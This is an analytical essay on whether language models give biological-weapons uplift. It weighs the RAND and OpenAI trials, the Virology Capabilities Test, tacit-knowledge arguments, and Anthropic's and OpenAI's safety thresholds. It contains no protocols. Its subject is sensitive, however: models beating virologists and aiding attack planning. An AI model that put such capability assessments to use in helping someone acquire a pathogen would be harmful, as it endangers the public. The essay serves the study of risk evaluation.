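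Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which makes sense because an attack needs both kinds of feasibility. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

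The plans from teams with a model were not significantly more viable than those from teams without one. DailyAI reported that they were marginally less viable and that no team produced a workable plan. Mouton and colleagues concluded that helping to plan a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of existing language models. They also found that the models' troubling answers mostly repeated information already on the internet.

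This null result should have changed people's minds only slightly. Having eight judges made each score more reliable, but there were only 15 plans, four of them from the internet-only group. By a standard calculation, a comparison of four teams with eleven has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if access to a model raises scores by about 1.8 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how far scores typically spread around their average.) An improvement of one standard deviation would be large in most research on people, but the exercise would have missed it about two times in three. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the models helped that much should have lowered that estimate to about 41%.

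Mouton and colleagues admitted much of this. They thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did, and they wanted more teams in any future study. They had deliberately formed three teams without some of the expertise that the other twelve had, and all three had access to a model. If the model group's average includes these teams, their missing expertise, rather than the model, could have lowered it.

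Another flaw worked in the opposite direction. When a reader asked about RAND's published design, before any results existed, 1a3orn objected that the teams weren't allowed to use printed books, whereas the models had almost certainly learned from textbooks, so the teams with a model had an unfair advantage. If that is right, the null result is somewhat stronger evidence than it looks, because the models failed to help even with that advantage. 1a3orn had also been suspicious of RAND because it had received $15 million from Open Philanthropy and its president sat on a trust that helps govern Anthropic. Yet RAND published a result that was inconvenient for those who wanted restrictions, which is evidence against the charge that research from this network could only support restrictions.

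### OpenAI's hundred participants and Marcus's objection

OpenAI's study, by Patwardhan and colleagues, also appeared in January 2024. Its 100 participants were 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates. Peppin and colleagues report that it compared GPT-4 with access to the internet and found no statistically significant uplift. Participants answered written questions, and experts marked the answers out of ten. OpenAI treated a mark of at least 8 as a sign of increased concern, but acknowledged that this threshold was fairly arbitrary. It also noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

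Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for arguing that language models are less capable than their makers claim, objected that OpenAI had hidden a real effect by correcting for multiple comparisons.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. If they make ten independent comparisons and AI makes no difference to any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives each of the ten a threshold of 0.5%. That brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but makes real effects easier to miss.

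The drawback is considerable in a study this small. Suppose that 25 of the doctorate holders had GPT-4 and 25 did not, and that GPT-4 really raises their scores by half a standard deviation.

| | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 0.5%, corrected for ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the effect | 41% | 13% |
| Belief in the effect after a null result, starting from 50% | 38% | 47% |
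| Effect that the study would detect 80% of the time | 0.8 standard deviations | 1.1 standard deviations |

Marcus was right that a null result on one comparison, after a strict correction, is hardly any evidence against a moderate effect, and anyone who took it as reassurance was mistaken. But that doesn't mean the correction hid an effect. A critic who picks the most alarming of ten results and judges it by the 5% threshold again faces a 40% chance of a false alarm. Even without the correction, Marcus could say only that GPT-4 may well have helped.

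A better argument for his side is that missing a real effect in a test for danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm, so a looser threshold could be the right choice. But the researchers would have to choose that threshold before they saw the data, or avoid the problem by naming one main measure in advance, such as RAND's single viability score.

Marcus objected after the result came out, though he could hardly have objected to OpenAI's analysis before seeing it. His objection can also be tested, because if the correction did hide an effect, a larger study with one main measure should find it. Evidence that he would have insisted on the correction for a positive result would count against him. Some later writers on biosecurity listed the study among those that found AI improves planning, at least to some extent, without mentioning that the difference wasn't significant.

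### How each side used the null results

Skeptics now had the evidence they had asked for. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not, at that time, significantly increase the risk that someone would create a bioweapon. In December, Peppin and colleagues judged from the published studies that access to information through existing models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" compared with having internet access.

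Peppin and colleagues went further than the studies allowed. A study that could easily have missed a large effect can't show that there is no meaningful one. They also wrote that every study comparing models with the internet had found a non-significant increase. Yet Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" in one of these studies, its test of Claude 3, and Peppin and colleagues themselves said it was unclear whether that uplift was significant. They did notice that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in all three controlled studies. Everyone should be more cautious about the three results because they could share a flaw.

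The skeptics do well on the first of the four questions. Critics had demanded an internet-only group before any controlled results came out, and they did not ask for something else when the results arrived. 1a3orn had already asked in 2023 whether lack of information was the real obstacle, so Peppin and colleagues' request for studies of the whole chain, from intention to release, was not a new demand. It also leads to a testable prediction that better information will do little for people who still have to make an experiment work.

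The second question, whether skeptics would have accepted a positive result from 15 teams, is harder for them. 1a3orn had called RAND's design untrustworthy in advance, and could have rejected a positive result without inconsistency. Peppin and colleagues faulted Anthropic for failing to report its methods and significance fully, and acknowledged that the samples in all these studies were small. But they still drew a fairly firm conclusion from the null results. If the results had been positive, they would probably have treated the small samples as a much bigger problem.

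Lentzos and colleagues relied less on the experiments. They argued in September 2024 that most of the information was already online for anyone good at searching, and that skill in handling living organisms was a greater barrier than obtaining them. They also forecast that AI in its current form was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in "the next few years". This forecast has the same weakness as Amodei's. If an attack happened in 2027, Lentzos and colleagues could say that the few years were over, or that AI had taken a new form.

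Proponents mostly answered that later models would be different, as some had said before the null results. Amodei had said it in July 2023. That October, Gopal and colleagues wrote that existing models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which releasing them openly does more harm than good, then added, "Future models will." RAND's own researchers accepted the possibility, and DailyAI quotes one of them, Mouton, as saying that the failure of today's models "doesn't preclude the possibility" that later ones would succeed.

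So nobody can fairly accuse these proponents of inventing the reply to escape an awkward result. If the reply is right, repeated trials with better models should find larger effects. But only Amodei attached a date to that prediction, and without a date nobody can say which trial should have found a larger effect.

The reply also defends only part of what proponents had said. Soice and colleagues thought that untrained people could already use the chatbots of 2023 to help them identify and acquire dangerous viruses, and anyone who believed this should have become slightly less confident after RAND's study. Amodei's extrapolation likewise started from the partial help that Anthropic thought existing models could give. The null results don't contradict him, because a model might help with a few difficult steps without improving a whole plan, but they left him with less public evidence for his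 starting point.

No one can tell whether proponents became less confident, because none of them had published a probability. Gopal and colleagues had written that their results echoed RAND's preliminary report, although that report did not yet compare the groups. Anyone who cites a study as support before it has results should comment if the results then point the other way.

A SecureBio employee commented on 1a3orn's essay that some people in the field base their views partly on evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. This may well be true, and it would explain why a public null result hardly changed their views, but it would also mean that outsiders can't check whether their confidence was ever justified. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information has to be beyond reproach in the reasoning it does show. The employee answered that governments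 often make security laws based on secret intelligence, but liked the suggestion of more open reasoning.

### A trial described in advance

In August 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti tried to break the pattern with an essay arguing that tests for dangerous capabilities should be harder. He imagined the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. If the model does well on a difficult knowledge test, critics can say that the test doesn't involve practical work. If it passes a troubleshooting test, they can say that a layperson might still not know what to ask. If it then helps people in a laboratory, they can say that the task was too easy, that terrorists don't have proper laboratories, or that the difficulty of planning and getting materials would stop them anyway.

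Righetti was worried because he found these objections credible. Like SecureBio, he thought that a model that fails such a test is probably safe but one that passes isn't clearly dangerous, so companies keep making the tests harder. He warned that as soon as 2025 or 2026, AI might match experts on every test that then existed while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. His forecast was good, as models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks and the argument continues.

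He proposed starting from the evidence that ought to convince people and working backwards. In a large trial, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, about three months and the use of a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. Anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment. Participants would have to do everything themselves, from finding the instructions to learning the manual skills. Righetti could imagine experts and decision-makers agreeing that an AI which passed such a test posed massive risks, and that companies should then accept massive costs to control them. The 2025 trial with 153 novices came closer to this design than anything before it.

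This answers the question of what would be convincing much better than either Amodei or 1a3orn had done, and Righetti published it before anyone had a result to defend. But he asked whether it would be frightening enough if 5% of people succeeded, or 50%, without giving an answer. He also did not say how much better the AI group would have to do than the internet group. If 50% succeeded in both, the world would be in serious trouble, but safeguards on AI would do little about it. Righetti was also much clearer about a positive result than a null one. He had called a model probably safe if it failed the easier tests, but he did not say whether he would conclude the same if the two groups in his trial did equally well.

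## 2025, when models passed the virology benchmark

Models beat experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, but the result did not convince the critics. It became the best-known example of what Righetti had feared. Proponents took the result to mean that chatbots now had the practical know-how whose absence was supposed to hold amateurs back. Skeptics answered that the test did not require any hands-on lab work.

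### The test and its results

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions for the test, drawn from problems in their own laboratories. SecureBio required contributors to have at least a year of graduate research experience, and they averaged almost six years. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

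Virologists then took the test, each answering only questions on methods they had named as their specialities. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Since no virologist answered the whole test, a fairer comparison is between each virologist and the model on the same questions. On that measure, o3 beat 94% of the virologists, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%.

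The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, dates the news to 22 April 2025. But the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024. When the skeptical reviews by Lentzos and colleagues and by Peppin and colleagues came out later that year, anyone could already use a model that outscored the typical specialist, although nobody had yet measured how the two compared.

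Scores have kept rising. Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. Hindustan Times gives scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, about 2.5 to 2.8 times the virologists' average. Novices working with models scored 28%, which is slightly above that average if the questions were comparable.

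An average of 22.1% seems very low for people answering questions about their own specialities. SecureBio's explanation is that each correct answer is the consensus of a few virologists, which individual experts were worse than expected at identifying. Models were better at it, probably because they had learned from the writings of so many specialists. A skeptic could argue that if working virologists score 22%, people can do virology without doing well on the VCT, so a high score may have little to do with success in the laboratory. But a virologist who gets stuck asks colleagues, while a novice working alone may have nobody to ask, and SecureBio's point is that a chatbot can now stand in for those colleagues.

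Peer reviewers decided which answers were right, and SecureBio noticed that models consistently disagreed with the answer key in a few cases. SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched them on such questions would speed up their work. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using a language model. So in early 2025 even the people who wrote the test had little experience of whether good written advice led to working experiments.

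### What kind of knowledge the test captures

The benchmark's builders wanted to measure tacit knowledge, which tests of textbook facts had missed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* describes the questions as requiring tacit knowledge that people can't easily find on the web. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that o3's result initially shocked his team. He came to think that people call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them, while a model can.

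If Götting is right, much of the knowledge tested by the VCT was already available in papers, online forums and patents, but in pieces that no one person would assemble. Skeptics would be making a bad argument if they replied that this knowledge was therefore never tacit. By that standard, nothing a model can write down counts as tacit, so no written test could show that models have tacit knowledge.

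Brent and McKelvey's definition of tacit knowledge creates a similar problem for the proponents. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), the two hold that knowledge stops being tacit once someone can put it into words. They then try to break laboratory know-how into separate capabilities that a model could explain. But a person can read an accurate explanation of a skill and still be unable to perform it.

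It is more useful to ask which skills a person needs and how long they take to learn. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay by Jia, Bostock and Mak that SecureBio published in October 2026, separates expert judgement, which someone could write down but usually hasn't, from muscle memory and from knowledge that a team holds collectively. The VCT mostly tests expert judgement. It can't test muscle memory, which Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* counts among the skills people learn from hands-on mentorship and not from reading.

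### Anthrax in Kazakhstan and a bomb in Norway

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, made the case for the importance of tacit knowledge in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, published in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. The book drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Revill and Jefferson, also writing before chatbots, took the opposing view that information technology had already partly eroded tacit knowledge.

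She described her main cases in a podcast episode from about 2023, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. A Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent a plant in Kazakhstan a sample and 400 pages of documents. The plant's staff tried for two years and failed. The designers then joined them, and success took another three years. At Vector, another Soviet facility, leading virologists needed five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Several veterans of the two programmes told her that making a biological weapon would be easy, then changed their minds as they talked her through each stage.

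These cases are good evidence that documents aren't enough. Unlike a document, a chatbot can answer questions, as the visiting designers did, though it can't show anyone what to do with their hands. The last three years at the Kazakh plant are harder for proponents to explain away, because the staff had the best advisers available and still needed all that time. But a terrorist might settle for much less than a military programme, which wants large amounts of a dependable weapon.

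On 12 June 2025, seven weeks after the VCT, Brent and McKelvey posted the first version of *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They rely on a different case, that of Anders Breivik, the far-right extremist who attacked Norway in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training, but he learned difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work involved in handling animal viruses. They also asked three models from 2024 for guidance on recovering live poliovirus, and judged the answers accurate.

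Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can master a dangerous technique without a teacher. He managed with the internet alone, so he isn't an example of uplift from AI, and nobody knows how many others tried and failed. He also worked with chemicals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks living organisms are harder to work with because they react unpredictably to handling and to their surroundings. Aum Shinrikyo's record fits her view, as the cult made a nerve agent but failed with anthrax and botulinum toxin. The poliovirus dialogues are evidence of what the models could write, but not of whether a novice could have followed it.

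Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that beginners learn these quickly. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision and weeks without it, learning to run a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. As evidence that the basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year. Most of those people presumably had teachers and a proper laboratory, so the figures are weak evidence of what someone could do alone in secret.

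The argument also creates a problem for proponents, because if people can easily learn laboratory skills without AI, then AI can't add much by teaching them. The overall danger would be greater than skeptics think, but the uplift would be smaller. A better argument for uplift is that novices can learn the manual skills in a few weeks of practice, while a model supplies the judgement that would otherwise take them years to acquire. The VCT supports the claim about judgement, but only a laboratory trial can test whether novices can combine a model's judgement with their own manual skills.

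In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that her opponents define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that someone could write down. She argues that some of it is unconscious, so experts pass it on by working beside a learner for a long time, often without either noticing. A team also has knowledge that no single member has, and this tends to disappear when the team splits up.

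She adds that users without the right background can't tell whether a model's advice is correct. This is a serious objection, because even o3 got more than half of the VCT's questions wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reported in November 2026 that models had frequently given novices incorrect advice in the 2025 laboratory trial. But bad advice is a different obstacle from a lack of tacit knowledge, and better models should give less of it.

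In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complained that people jump to extreme conclusions about every new technology instead of asking whether it helps by half a percent or by 10%. She is right, but she hasn't given a figure for chatbots either.

### Did the skeptics drop a demand?

Lentzos and colleagues had also named skill with living organisms as a major barrier seven months before the VCT result came out, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did not invent her objection to avoid the implications of that result.

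Transformer describes early skepticism as resting on the idea that chatbots couldn't tell people anything they couldn't already find online. The VCT is good evidence against this, because its builders removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching. Skeptics who had made only that argument are therefore in a weaker position, and any of them who first mentioned bench skills in April 2025 moved the goalpost. This doesn't apply to 1a3orn, Peppin and colleagues or Lentzos and colleagues, who had all raised obstacles other than access to information before then.

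A more serious charge would be that a skeptic named expert-level troubleshooting as the missing evidence, then dropped the demand once models met it. No example has come to light. Righetti described hypothetical critics who would do this, and SecureBio complains about people who dismiss all benchmarks but names none. A skeptic may well have done it in a talk or interview, but the charge is unproven until an accuser can quote that person from before and after the result.

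If o3 had scored 5%, many skeptics would surely have cited the score as proof that chatbots lack practical know-how. Anyone who would have done so must accept 43.8% as at least some evidence that chatbots have it. Hardly anyone seems to have written down in advance how much a high score should matter, except forecasters who were asked about the VCT.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley came close to making a prediction that the VCT could test. Her interviewer on the podcast imagined an automated assistant that could look at a dish and tell you whether the cells were healthy. She doubted this was possible, because the machine would have to contain tacit knowledge. Two years later, models were beating virologists on the VCT, where two-thirds of the questions include an image. That should have weakened her doubt, but not by much, because an expert had chosen each picture and described each problem, and a novice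 would have to do both alone.

In her later article, she accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems but still expects novices to struggle. She may have changed her mind a little, or this may have been her view all along. To her credit, she also said in the podcast that she would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave more predictably, a capability the VCT doesn't test for.

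The skeptics do better at making new predictions, because a laboratory trial can test whether novices who give better answers with AI still fail at lab work.

### From ruling danger out to raising the alarm

Proponents face a similar charge. Righetti and SecureBio have both defended tests as a way to rule out danger, but when models did well on the VCT, proponents cited the scores as a sign of danger.

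In the week of the VCT's release, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs and which helped build the VCT, relayed its researchers' recommendation that public systems should exclude virology skills with a high potential for misuse. Seth Donoughe, a researcher at SecureBio, had a milder reaction. The results made him a "little nervous", according to TIME's *NEW LAB PARTNER*.

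The dates don't show that these people changed their position. The VCT's builders don't seem to have said before April 2025 that the test was useful only for ruling out danger. They treated a high score as a warning from the day they published one, and SecureBio's essay about ruling out danger didn't appear until 2026. Righetti had doubted in 2024 that passing a test showed danger, but he isn't responsible for what others said. The builders can still be faulted for apparently not saying, before they tested the models, which score would worry them.

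Using the same test both to reassure and to warn is also consistent. Under the expected-belief rule, anyone who would worry less after a low score has to worry more after a high one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks it 30% likely that a new model could materially help novices. A model that could help them would pass the test 95% of the time, and one that couldn't would pass half the time. Her estimate should fall to about 4% if the model fails and rise to about 45% if it passes. A pass is therefore evidence of danger, though the test is far better at ruling danger out than at establishing it.

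By this standard Donoughe's reaction was about right. SecureBio also said in its account of the VCT that the test doesn't measure hazard as such, and promised studies of whether AI improves results in real laboratories. Hendrycks and Hiscott claimed more than the test could support, since no amateur had used a model in it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, later went further still, heading part of an interview on the subject "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". Some of SecureBio's own researchers were more careful. In early 2026 they helped write *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the observation that it was still unclear whether models helped novices, despite the high scores.

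The proponents at least had a good reason to become more worried, because SecureBio hadn't expected models to beat the experts. But by late 2026 everyone expects a new model to beat the virologists, so a proponent who presents each new record as a fresh reason for alarm is largely counting the same evidence again.

SecureBio also argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one. This is a good reason to take precautions on weak evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

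SecureBio admits that researchers poorly understand how benchmark scores relate to real harm, and it sensibly proposes a way to find out. Researchers would go through the records of a laboratory trial, identify where a model's advice helped or failed the participants, and check whether the model's performance on benchmark questions about the same problems predicts those results. If so, researchers could use benchmarks to estimate the uplift from later models without repeating the trial. Otherwise, proponents would have to stop treating a high score as a sign that novices can do more in the laboratory.

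## The thresholds AI companies set and revised, 2023 to 2026

Unlike most people who argued over the VCT, the leading AI companies had said in advance what they would do about a worrying result. From 2023 they published safety frameworks, which describe the model capabilities that would lead them to tighten their safeguards. These frameworks are the most explicit evidential commitments in the dispute, meaning dated public statements, made before a result, of what whoever makes them would believe or do given each possible result.

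A company can change such a commitment by interpreting uncertain results more or less strictly, replacing the test, or revising what it promised to do in response. Anthropic has done all three, and it publishes more about its tests than its competitors do.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 was the ordinary set and ASL-3 was stricter. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It also hoped the thresholds would create agreement about the risk. Once a model reached one, the company could take its evidence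 to governments and other developers and ask them to act too.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the test was whether access to a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with a world without language models. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced a more specific threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in October 2024. By May 2025, a model would reach this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. But a footnote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) uses the wording "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which is a lower threshold because a model could meet it by helping with only one of the three. Neither version gives a figure for "significantly".

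The October 2024 revision also changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. The policy no longer specified tests in advance and instead required Anthropic to make a case that each model was sufficiently far below the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This reasoning is sensible because models quickly outgrow tests, but a company that doesn't specify its tests in advance has much more freedom to choose ones that suit it.

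Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had broken the literal terms of its first policy in several small ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses had little effect on safety. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

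In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed ASL-3 so that the security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that a biological attacker was more likely to get help by tricking the public version than by stealing a copy, and that few employees were capable of the theft. This may well be right, but the timing is awkward because the company relaxed the standard about a week before it first applied to a model.

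OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It would rate a model High if the model could help someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create a weapon, or if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated High once safeguards were in place. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework, removing help for experts from the High level and keeping it at the next level up, Critical. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

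Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework of "critical capability levels" and planned tests that would give a warning before a model reached one. This at least allows for the fact that nobody can tell exactly when a model reaches a level.

The companies also had to choose a baseline for comparing models. OpenAI's 2025 revision uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses those available in 2023. A fixed date matters because chatbots have become part of what anyone can find online. If a company compared each new model with the best free chatbot of the day, it could report little uplift every time while the total help available kept growing.

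### The planning trial and the decision of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the system card, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic reported a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

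The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic had put the acceptable level at 2.8-fold or less and concluded that 5-fold or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8-fold limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 and released the model with the stricter safeguards.

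Anthropic set the level of significant risk at five times the internet group's score. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, pointed out that five times that group's 25% is 125%. If 100% was the top mark, no model could have reached that level. Anthropic also gave an alternative level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was out of reach too, because the internet group left only 75 points to gain. Both figures would fit an internet group that scored 20% and a model group that scored 100%, so Anthropic may have expected a weaker control group. With a 20% baseline, 2.8-fold uplift corresponds to a score of 56%, which the Opus 4 group beat.

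The trial was also too small to establish whether Opus 4's uplift was above or below the acceptable level. Anthropic gave the internet group's score as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If that group had scored 22% and the Opus 4 group's score had stayed the same, the uplift would have been 2.86-fold, above the acceptable level. The uplift would have been over fivefold at 12%, the bottom of the stated range, and only about 1.7-fold at 38%, the top.

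*Activating ASL3 protections* notes that Anthropic's policy already required stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A result just under the threshold in a small trial hardly shows that. So although a skeptic could complain that Anthropic treated a result below its own acceptable level as worrying, the company was reading the result more strictly under uncertainty, following a rule it had announced beforehand. It hadn't announced how far below the threshold was far enough. It treated 1.70-fold as far enough and 2.53-fold as too close, and outsiders can't tell what it would have done at 2.1-fold.

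The other biological tests in the card do not settle the matter either.

| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written planning trial | 2.8-fold or less acceptable, 5-fold or more significant risk | 2.53-fold | 1.70-fold |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
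| VCT | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Opus 4 exceeded the level that indicates danger on one virology task but did slightly worse than earlier Claude models on the weapons questions, whose marking Anthropic considered unreliable. Sonnet 4 also beat the experts on the VCT, and both its virology scores fell in the middle zone that called for further evaluation. Anthropic still released it under ASL-2 because its uplift was smaller and because Deloitte's specialists, who had questioned the models for three days, found it clearly less useful to an attacker than Opus 4. However, the uplift trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Sonnet 4 would have been hard to clear by applying the table mechanically, so Anthropic must have used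 judgement.

It isn't clear how much the results mattered to the decision on Opus 4. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out the risk. But in its separate report on the activation, Anthropic wrote that after releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown that this was necessary. Both accounts can be true, since a company can plan a precaution early and then find no reason to cancel it. But if Anthropic would have activated the safeguards at 1.7-fold as well as at 2.5-fold, outsiders can learn almost nothing about the danger from the activation. Because the activation was a precaution, a proponent can't cite it as proof that Opus 4 was dangerous.

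Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them, and reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that it didn't. The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. As a precaution, it treated the system as High in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A reader who sees only the word "High" could easily mistake the rating for a finding that the agent had this ability.

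### Companies as their own examiners

Critics object that companies write, run and grade their own tests. This is partly unfair to Anthropic, because Deloitte graded the planning trial and outside organisations such as SecureBio wrote several of the other tests. But Anthropic chose and paid these organisations, set the levels of concern and decided what the results meant.

Ho and Berg argue that a company has a reason to test or report too little, because finding a danger means extra safeguards that slow it down. They would trust outside bodies more, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, though these often lack access to a model before its release. The companies also keep many details secret, so outsiders have to take much of what they report on trust. Secrecy is reasonable where details would help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubt that this explains all of it. Publishing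 the maximum score in the planning trial, for example, would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

Companies also differ widely in how much they test. Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found even less testing from Google DeepMind and Meta. They knew of no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. In a comparison of seven developers, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with a trial involving human participants. OpenAI had run such a trial with GPT-4 and Meta had run one with Llama 3, so the comparison presumably covered only newer models. Because each company uses its own private tests, nobody can say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although Ho and Berg thought it about as capable as Opus 4.

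They were not much more impressed by the public benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They thought the VCT was by far the most informative. One part of LAB-Bench, by contrast, asks models to find errors that its builders inserted into published laboratory procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

Ho and Berg found no strong evidence in any of these tests that amateurs could build biological weapons with AI, but still thought that activating ASL-3 was largely justified. The danger remained plausible after the tests, and Ho and Berg doubted that companies could regularly run the tests of manual skill and laboratory access that the strongest skeptics would want.

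These two judgements are compatible, since a precaution can be worth taking on weak evidence. As an invented example, suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worth having once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. A skeptic who criticizes the decision to activate the safeguards has to argue that the chance of danger was tiny or that the safeguards would do far more harm than Anthropic thought. Saying that the danger was unproven isn't enough, since Anthropic had said so too.

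### Replacing tests that models outgrew

By May 2025 the VCT could no longer help Anthropic rule out danger. Anthropic's previous model had already beaten the virologists, so the company declared the test saturated, meaning that models now did too well on it for another high score to be informative.

Replacing a saturated test is reasonable, but it can hide the fact that a model has crossed a threshold. If a company says that a model would be worrying if it matched the experts, and the model then matches them, the company shouldn't just announce that the test has become too easy. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by listing the VCT threshold as reached for Opus 4 and counting the test among several that stopped it from ruling out ASL-3. But it cleared Sonnet 4 despite the same result, so by then reaching the VCT threshold wasn't enough to keep a model from being cleared.

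Anthropic was more careful about another set of questions, on the creative engineering of harmless organisms, which it used to check for the more advanced danger of new weapons. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected experts to score about 10%, but Anthropic had no human scores for comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 41%, and Opus 4 scored 45%. Because there was no clear pass mark, Anthropic treated a score similar to the previous model's as weak evidence of safety. It also warned that this reasoning can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which small increases carry models past an important threshold unnoticed.

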